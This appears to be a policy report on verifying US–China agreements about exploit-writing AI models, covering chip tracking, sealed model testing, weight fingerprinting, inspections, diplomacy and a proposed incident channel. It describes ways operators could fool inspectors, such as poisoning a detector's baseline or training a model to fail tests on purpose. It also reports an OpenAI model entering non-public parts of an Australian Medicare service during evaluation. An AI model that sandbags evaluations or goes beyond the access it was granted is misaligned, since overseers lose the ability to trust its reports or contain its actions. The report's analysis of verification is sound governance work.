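| Sensors on a chip's power supply | Whether the chip is training a model | Laboratory test |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | Design only |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Early research |

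### Looking for undeclared models

Each government would first declare its large data centres, its AI chips and its most capable models, and inspectors would visit to check the declaration. Declarations also help against hidden sites, because the world has a limited number of AI chips and a secret project can't be using the ones that inspectors have already accounted for.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly because such sites need distinctive cooling equipment. In the one open study it relies on, a computer program found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and use about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. Even a site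 with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner actively hides it.

Sales records narrow the search for unaccounted-for chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work. Because very few companies can make these chips, an international registry could track each new one from the factory to its data centre, but it would help less with tracking chips already sold. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

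A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia now requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software, and will also send people to check sites. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has given no start date, and the Georgetown research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Checks this accurate could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not whether it was in a university or an army base in the same city.

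Armed forces would object to revealing even that much. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest research on data centres in containers. Inspectors would examine these and fit them with monitoring equipment before the owner moved them to a secret location.

People may be more likely than satellites to expose a small project. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert work. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI scheme could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Its success would depend on how many people knew about the project and how loyal they were to it.

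### Testing a model without seeing it

Once a developer has declared a model, foreign testers need to measure it. The developer won't want to share the weights, and the testers won't want to share their secret test tasks. Both could put their material into a sealed computer system that neither controls alone and that releases only the score.

Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this, with code that all the parties could inspect before it ran. The code has an advantage over a human inspector because developers can design it to retain only the result. The organisations were friendly, though, and none was trying to steal the others' secrets.

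A test between rivals would need hardware that both trust. Some chips, including the H100, offer "confidential computing", which protects data from the computer's owner and produces a signed record of the code that ran. Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread over many chips, which frontier models require. Researchers have also broken an earlier Intel version of the technology several times. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip for hidden features without destroying it, which would worry a Chinese government asked to rely on an American design.

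Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and guard a neutral data centre together. Nobody has built such a centre, and it would need extraordinary security because it would hold copies of valuable models from several countries.

An exploit test suits this arrangement because a program can grade the result and the exploits never need to leave the test site. The developer's best scaffold would also have to be brought into the site. Sealing the test does not correct any flaws in how it measures the model.

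### Matching the model in use to the one tested

Before the test, inspectors would record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters computed from the file. Changing even one parameter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. Inspectors can therefore check later that a file is the one they tested. But a company could show them that file and run a different model for its customers.

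*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check whether a company is serving customers the same model weights that were tested. A tap on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world would fingerprint the traffic without revealing it. An auditor could later pick a moment and demand the original data, which the company would have to send to a sealed facility. If the company altered the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint. In the facility, the auditor could re-run a customer's request on the tested weights and see whether the answer was the same.

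Even without cheating, two runs of the same computation can differ slightly because of the order in which chips add up numbers. The auditor has to tolerate these small differences, and a cheater may try to hide within them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks such systems and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies hope to supply this technology, but published attacks are a good reason to take the work seriously. Cankaya and colleagues' method does not cover undeclared chips.

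Inspectors also need to know whether a company is secretly training a model further. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a sensor outside a chip to record the current flowing into it for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, in which the chip was idle or answering requests, and then tried to hide training from it in five ways. When Kimpson disguised training by alternating it with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

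This laboratory result is encouraging, but it has a serious weakness: the detector relies on an honest first recording. If the operator secretly runs training while inspectors are making that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it afterwards. The sensor also measures only what kind of work the chip is doing, so it cannot distinguish a model writing an exploit from one writing a poem, because both are answering requests.

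Meters built into chips could count every operation the chips perform, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips have them. In one kind of proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights during training, and a verifier reruns parts of the training to confirm the record. Researchers have not yet made such methods efficient and secure enough for a treaty.

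### Checking users and protecting weights

Inspectors could check compliance with access rules using methods that exist today. They could compare a random sample of customer files with company registers, and pose as unqualified customers to see whether the developer gives them access. Scher suggests similar sting operations to catch people who would sell computing power to a secret AI project. Customer activity logs are too sensitive to hand over, but software in a sealed facility could search them for attacks on systems the customer wasn't authorized to target and show inspectors only the suspicious cases.

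Customer files don't cover a company's own staff. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they divide their computing power between research and outside customers, and that auditors check the reports. This would reveal a large internal project, but a few employees using the model to attack someone would hardly change the totals.

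Security inspectors can count the people with access to the weights and hire a team to try to steal them. They can also slow a theft over the network by capping outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copying it at ten megabytes a second would take more than 27 hours, and the guards might notice. But an insider could carry the same terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

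### Why exploit-writing is harder to verify

Most verification proposals cover the training of the largest models. Baker and colleagues study only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, because checking smaller projects would be more intrusive and require more precise tools. This scope covers the training of a new frontier model, but a state that already has a model's weights can do a great deal with far fewer chips.

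It might, for example, retrain the model on security material, which made Moonshot's internal version of K3.1 Pro better at writing exploits than the released version. Ansari lists this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, among the ways around a compute threshold. Another is distillation, which could pass some of a large model's skill to a smaller one. Little evidence exists so far on how well very small models can write exploits, but inspectors could not safely assume that they never will.

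A better scaffold is even harder to detect, because it consists of ordinary software and instructions. Someone could write it on a laptop without changing the fingerprint of the model's weights. Inspectors could learn about it only from people, stored code or what the model did.

Satellites reliably find only sites with about 10,000 chips, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 for running Kimi K3, less than 1/150 as many. At 64 chips each, the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips could run about 7,000 copies. Even research on new methods can require little computing capacity. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the capacity of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new techniques in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

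States would also run these models inside their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that examining public AI products would miss systems that a government uses for cyberattacks. The few people involved would be vetted and sworn to secrecy, which makes a whistleblower less likely. Harack and colleagues go further in a footnote, calling robust agreements on creating cyberweapons infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret.

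They are probably right about state hacking, but a treaty could still cover commercial developers, who need large data centres, thousands of employees and paying customers. Preventing copies from leaving monitored chips would help most. Baker and colleagues think chip features or network taps might eventually show that a model's weights stayed encrypted except on approved hardware. Scher considers chips that run only approved models, but notes that similar locks on digital films and music have a poor record.

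### One model from declaration to use

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on 20,000 chips and wants to offer it to customers under a treaty between China and the United States. The table shows how the model would go through the checks, assuming the prototypes work.

| Step | What inspectors do | How someone could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Compare the company's notice with chip and power records | Train or improve another model on unregistered chips |
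| Fingerprint | Record the fingerprint of the weights before the test | Submit a weaker version and hide the stronger one |
| Sealed test | Run both governments' tasks in the neutral data centre and release only the scores | Withhold the best scaffold, or train the model to fail on purpose |
| Start of service | Tap the cables, then re-run random requests on the tested weights | Answer a few chosen requests with a different model |
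| Customer check | Review files and try to open accounts under false names | Sell access to a convincing front company |
| Weight security | Inspect the site and try to break in | Secretly give a copy to an intelligence agency |
| Update | Fingerprint and test each new version | Improve the scaffold and leave the weights alone |

If the company answers 1% of requests with an untested model, the inspectors need to re-run only 300 random requests to have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the untested model answered (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

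The inspectors are much less likely to catch a single attack. ExploitBench allows a model 300 turns to write an exploit, so suppose the company uses the untested model for 300 of the 100 million requests it handles that day. Even if the inspectors re-run 30,000 requests, the chance that they pick at least one of the 300 is about 9%. They could raise that chance by having software select requests that look like hacking, but an operator can disguise those requests or split them into innocent-looking pieces, as the spies of 2025 did.

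These checks could therefore make it risky for a company to sell an untested model to the public, but they would do little to stop the company from giving its government a copy to run elsewhere.

### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar conflict because factories have trade secrets and governments have military ones. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites, where they may examine records and interview staff. Challenge inspections can cover any other site, but Scher reports that none had taken place as of June 2026.

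The host can't refuse a challenge inspection, but it can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer displays. It can ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and can limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains listed substances. A sealed exploit test would work like this last restriction, since inspectors would get a score without seeing how the model achieved it.

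Much of the rest would not work for AI. Inspectors can hardly check a model if the host may log off the computers. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. During that time they can watch the exits, and a nerve agent may leave traces in the soil or the pipes, but someone hiding a model could move the weights to another city over the network and wipe the disks in an afternoon. An AI treaty would therefore need permanent monitoring of declared data centres, as well as visits. The United States already does something similar at nuclear power plants, which have had resident government inspectors since 1978.

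An inspectorate roughly the size of the IAEA's could probably cover the large data centres that train or run frontier models, but not the far larger number of buildings that could hold 64 chips. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) in Sweden, the IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, and about 100 people enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. That number has surely grown, but only some of these centres train or run frontier models.

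### A demonstration that would be good enough

No treaty has perfect verification. In 1988 George Shultz, the US secretary of state, admitted there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" while defending a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. That same year, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments could check limits on the size of tests. The treaty that set those limits dated from 1974 but did not enter into force until 1990.

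The United States and China could do something similar with AI without exposing any real secrets. Researchers from both countries have started to discuss it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two governments could turn shared goals into claims that inspectors can check. They say the methods still need research and testing.

The two governments could place a few hundred chips in a third country and run an open-weight model on them, with harmless planted files in place of secret weights and test tasks. One side would operate the system for 100 rounds while the other inspected it, and then they would swap roles. In 50 rounds chosen at random, the operator would cheat. It might substitute a version of the model with extra security training, train the model further in secret, serve unapproved customers or smuggle out a copy of the weights.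 Throughout, each side would also try to steal the other's planted files.

The verification would be good enough for declared developers if, in each direction, inspectors caught at least 45 of the 50 violations and made no more than two false accusations in the honest rounds, and neither side obtained a planted file. Catching 45 of 50 would put the true detection rate between about 78% and 97%, so a company that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly get caught. Some of the violations should be as small as a single exploit, because testing only large ones would make the system look better than it is.

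Undeclared models would need a separate trial. A government could hide ten clusters of 64 chips in ordinary buildings and give foreign inspectors three months to find them using satellite images, electricity records, chip registries and interviews. If the inspectors found seven or more, even an intelligence agency would have reason to fear detection. Judging by the evidence so far, they would probably find very few. In that case, a treaty should not promise to verify what states do with these models in secret.

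## Whether rival cyber powers would bind themselves

Inspectors could probably check declared developers but not secret government work, so an agreement on exploit-writing models would depend heavily on whether the strongest states wanted to comply. The United States and China matter most because they are the two states that produce frontier models. Russia has no frontier developer, but its intelligence services are skilled at hacking, and many ransomware gangs work from its territory.

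### What the three governments want

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House website, on pages such as *ICYMI* (2026), lists "Lead the World in SI" first among its top priorities. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The administration doesn't deny that models can be dangerous, and in the Action Plan it told CAISI to test them for national-security risks. But it opposes rules made by other countries or by the UN.

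After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China called for AI to stay under human control and opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers American export controls. Beijing therefore wants both safety rules and freer trade in technology.

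Russia has argued for a treaty on state behaviour online for longer than most countries. In 2023 it and four partners gave the UN an outline of a binding convention on "international information security", based on sovereign equality and non-interference. But Western governments distrust the term "information security" because it can cover political speech as well as hacking.

President Putin showed little interest in strict obligations when he met Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three issued a declaration on nuclear risks, UN reform and fuel supplies, which Putin said set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration also warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction, according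 to Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026). The court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, so the warning had little to do with AI. But none of the three governments has offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI developers.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. In July, officials were planning to hold the first round under the Trump administration in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

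On the day the September summit opened, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi said publicly during the visit that AI must develop under human control, which fits poorly with Trump's account.

At the summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China confirmed both arrangements in a one-page statement with few details. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry kept calling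 the talks an AI dialogue.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next round to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the agenda item closest to a rule on exploit-writing. But the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)), and China's public summary did not mention testing.

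In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to address AI security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told the same gathering of Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose regulation that stifled it. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, while Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts. The difference matters because "robust" would extend his objection beyond international rules to strong domestic ones.

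The American accounts of the November round's results came in television interviews. Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither result places a duty on developers of exploit-writing models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

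### An incident channel without instructions

The channel is the most useful result so far, but the governments have not explained how it will work. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, the governments had still not announced who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

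In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until September. If the model had entered a server at China's health ministry instead, investigators in Beijing could have traced the intrusion to an American company and had no explanation for three months.

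In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres, which already exchanged messages about missile tests, to warn each other about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering with the presidential election. A hotline can also fail because one side refuses to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

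| Question | What the governments have said | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious incident" involving one side's models | An AI agent enters a system in the other country without permission, or somebody steals the weights of a covered model |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing in public | A civilian technical office in each country, on duty day and night, with a direct line to the armed forces |
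| What follows? | Nothing in public | The receiver confirms the message within an hour, the sender helps stop the agent, and a written account follows within three days |

An alert should not count as an admission of guilt. Otherwise lawyers on both sides would advise their governments to keep quiet until they were certain what had happened, which could take weeks.

### Governments want exploits too

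The intelligence agencies that would advise leaders on a treaty use exploits themselves, so they are unlikely to give up a model that writes them cheaply. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, relied on four zero-days. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a Chinese state group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some US infrastructure networks for at least five years.

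Spy agencies might still support limits on everyone else. When a capable model becomes public, others find and fix flaws that an agency was secretly using, and more attackers can get into the networks of the agency's own government. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. The treaty did not require either country to give up its own bombs, and they probably would not have agreed to it if it had.

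A deal on exploit-writing models could follow that pattern by restricting the sale and publication of models but not how governments use them. This would be easier to negotiate than a ban on state hacking. But it would leave people exposed to the most skilled attackers, and dependent states would have good reason to ask what they were getting in return.

### The leader and the follower

Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, a rule that slows American developers makes the United States less safe unless it slows Chinese developers as much.

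China has the opposite worry, that a treaty would make its second place permanent. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China would have the same objection to a cap on the computing power used to train models. Japan accepted a lower rank in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

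Rules about release are less unequal than rules about training. Suppose American developers are five months ahead of Chinese ones and must hold each new model back for 30 days of tests. The tests use up a fifth of that lead if Chinese developers have no such duty, but the lead stays the same if both sides must test. A rule that delays the publication of dangerous weights would fall mainly on Chinese companies, which publish the strongest open-weight models. A package with both rules would therefore be easier for each country to accept, because the other would be burdened too.

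The balance would not be perfect, because American agencies could already be using the new model during the tests, and Chinese officials know this. Chinese agencies could do the same with a Chinese model, but that model would usually be weaker.

### Who did it?

Other states can punish a violation only if they know who committed it. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. The United States and China regularly accuse each other of cyberattacks. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three alleged NSA agents whom they accused of attacking the Asian Winter Games. The public evidence that a Chinese state group ran the 2025 hacking campaign using Claude Code comes largely from Anthropic's own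 analysis.

AI agents make it harder to establish who is responsible for an attack. An investigator who traces a break-in to an agent must also find out who was running it and whether that person meant it to break in. Investigators may be able to learn both from the developer's logs if the model is hosted, but the developer has no such logs for a downloaded model. If a gang in Brazil attacks a bank with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the use of a Chinese model is not evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

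Some duties can avoid this problem because they apply no matter who is to blame. The voluntary UN norms of 2015 call on states to respond to reasonable requests to stop harmful activity coming from their territory. A binding version could require a government to shut down an attacking server within 24 hours, whoever rented it. If China or the United States repeatedly failed to do so, the other could object without first proving who wrote the exploit.

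### Would military use be exempt?

A binding standard would almost certainly exempt military uses. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU's AI Act both exclude them, and no government is likely to let a rival test the models its military relies on.

The agreement Bessent described wouldn't change this. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", then spoke of "major" military actions, which would allow smaller ones without human involvement. Even under the stricter version, an officer could approve a target and have a model write the exploit and break in. Human involvement can prevent an agent from starting a conflict on its own, but it doesn't limit how well the agent attacks.

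An exemption for the armed forces would also cover much peacetime state hacking. Since 2010, the director of the NSA has also led the US military's Cyber Command. China gave its army a separate Cyberspace Force in 2024, and Russian military intelligence carries out many of the attacks that Western governments blame on Moscow. A civilian agency barred from using a model could ask a military unit to run it.

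Negotiators could narrow the exemption by applying it only to deliberate use, not accidents. A military laboratory would not have to reveal its models, but it would have to contain its tests, guard the weights and use the incident channel if an agent escaped. Armed forces have as much reason as anyone to want these rules, because an escaped agent could provoke a response to an attack that nobody ordered.

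### Chip controls

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on advanced AI chips that took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Until then, Chinese developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. Experts cited by Castillo and Kurtenbach said the rule closed a significant loophole.

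Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that estimate is right, the controls could slow Chinese exploit-writing models more than anything in the dialogue. They also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

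Chinese commentators were already voicing this suspicion in July, when they predicted that Washington would tighten its controls and said that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). The first prediction has come true, and the second is plausible. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy with a licence, as China tries to build its own. He thought China was many years behind, though. American officials have grievances too. In a spring memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports.

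US export controls on chips also make a treaty harder to enforce. Several of the proposed designs would punish violations by cutting off advanced chips, but the United States already withholds its best chips from China, so the threat is much weaker. Washington could strengthen it by easing some controls in return for Chinese compliance and reimposing them after a breach. However, neither Trump nor Bessent has shown any interest in this, and China could keep using any chips already delivered.

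### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a state gains G if it secretly breaks the agreement and gets away with it. If the others catch it, it loses the gain and suffers a penalty S. With a chance p of getting caught, it can expect on average:

(1 − p)G − pS

A government can expect no net gain from cheating once the probability of detection, p, reaches G/(G + S), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and S is the penalty if caught. If the penalty is twice the gain, the threshold is one third, so even inspectors who miss most violations could deter a government that weighs gains and penalties this way.

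However, a hacker who has copied a rival's secret files does not have to give them back. If the state keeps the gain even when caught, it can expect G − pS, and the threshold rises to G/S.

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of detection needed if the cheat loses the gain | If the cheat keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| Twice | 33% | 50% |
| Five times | 17% | 20% |
| Ten times | 9% | 10% |

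In the earlier example of a Chinese company, inspectors had about a 9% chance of catching an untested model that wrote a single exploit. To deter cheating at those odds, the penalty would have to be ten or eleven times the gain. A government might expect such a penalty for selling a dangerous model to the public, but would be unlikely to expect it for one act of espionage, because states have spied on one another for centuries and have rarely been punished severely.

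The formula assumes that honest states are never punished. If an honest state instead has a 10% chance of being wrongly accused and punished, it has less reason to comply, and p must reach (G + 0.1S)/(G + S). With a penalty of twice the gain, this raises the threshold from 33% to 40%. Disputed attribution therefore weakens a treaty even when inspectors catch many real violations.

The formula also assumes that one decision-maker weighs the gain against the penalty, but a spy agency may enjoy the gain while exporters and consumers bear the sanctions. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries may not follow through, and a government that expects this will treat S as small. Fear can matter more than profit, since a state may cheat because it thinks its rival is cheating and cannot bear to be the only one without the best tools. The formula also doesn't cover accidents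 like the one in Australia, where nobody decided to break a rule.

A government will sign a treaty only if it expects the treaty to make it better off. A state that gains a lot from hacking may not benefit, even if every member would comply.

### The pledge of 2015

The United States and China have tried to limit hacking before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It included no inspections or agreed penalties, but the United States had been preparing sanctions in the weeks before the summit.

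The private security firm CrowdStrike saw Chinese hackers try to break into seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the pledge. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by another security firm, FireEye, found that intrusions by Chinese groups had nevertheless fallen sharply, although 13 groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between the pledge and June 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also attributed it to Xi's military reforms, public exposure of the hackers and American legal action.

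In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by annoying the United States.

This record supports modest optimism. The pledge probably reinforced a decline in intrusions that was already under way, and it seems to have had some effect for about two years. Some of the fall in detected intrusions may also reflect better hiding, since security firms can count only the break-ins they find. Both governments could accept the pledge because it banned one clearly described activity and left the rest of their spying alone. It eroded when their relationship deteriorated.

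An agreement on exploit-writing models would face a similar risk. It would need to offer benefits that both sides would still want during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. Warnings about runaway AI agents are more likely to meet that requirement than restraint in espionage.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

States decided in November 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks took place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. The members agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but not on a definition of these weapons or on whether they wanted a treaty.

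On 21 November 2026, countries negotiating at the U.N. agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the countries have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

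If negotiations on exploit-writing models went at this pace, the members would start drafting in 2039. The pace was slow partly because decisions required consensus, which let one reluctant military power delay everyone, and partly because several countries were already developing the weapons and expected to need them. Several countries are also developing exploit-writing models and expect to need them.

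The same convention worked much faster on a narrower subject. In October 1995 its members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and the ban took effect in 1998. Few armies depended on such lasers, and the rule was easy to understand. Negotiating a general treaty on "AI in cyber operations" would be more like the talks on autonomous weapons. A ban on letting an autonomous agent attack the systems that control nuclear weapons would be closer to the laser ban, since no nuclear power wants a machine to interfere with another's command system by mistake. It would also build on what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024.

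### A narrow deal on shared dangers

The main reason to expect any deal is that criminals and runaway agents threaten all three countries. WannaCry infected about a thousand computers at Russia's interior ministry and disrupted payments at Chinese petrol stations. A month later the destructive program NotPetya, which the United States and Britain blame on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. In November 2023, ransomware disrupted the New York unit of ICBC, China's largest bank, and interfered with trading in US government bonds.

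The shared interest is weaker for Russia. Some ransomware avoids computers that use Russian, which suggests that the gangs try not to anger the local authorities. Russia arrested members of the REvil gang at Washington's request in January 2022, but cooperation collapsed after it invaded Ukraine the following month. A first agreement would therefore do better to start with the United States and China and let Russia join the warning system later.

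The United States and China could start with technical exchanges that reveal little. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests sharing limited, non-sensitive information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before there is an emergency. That seems sensible, because officials who have never spoken are unlikely to believe each other in a crisis.

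The best model may be the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks, but it didn't limit the size of either fleet. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement was binding, but it didn't need a US Senate vote because the president concluded it as an executive agreement. Dangerous incidents became less common, and the two navies kept meeting through much of the worst hostility of the early 1980s.

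A similar agreement on exploit-writing models could start with five duties:

1. Each government warns the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory has entered a system in the other country without permission, and helps to stop it.
2. Developers and government laboratories keep tests of hacking ability away from outside networks, and can shut them down immediately.
3. Neither government lets an autonomous agent operate against the other's nuclear command systems.
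4. Each government shuts down servers in its territory that criminals are using to attack the other country's hospitals, power grids or banks.
5. Each government tests its strongest models for exploit-writing before anyone sells access to them or publishes their weights, and tells the other the score.

The first two duties would be easiest to accept, because they concern accidents that neither side wants and complying with them would reveal little about a model's abilities. The third would be almost impossible to verify, but a government that broke it would risk a nuclear crisis for limited gain. The fourth would cause arguments over which servers belonged to criminals and which to spies.

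The fifth is the only one that would restrain the models themselves. It would need a testing law in the United States, where Trump opposes regulation and Congress has passed none. Trump might accept a short test more readily if it also applied to China's open-weight models, which his Treasury secretary calls dangerous. Xi could present the same test as the safety coordination he asked for in Shenzhen. Both leaders would still have to bar their companies from selling models that fail.
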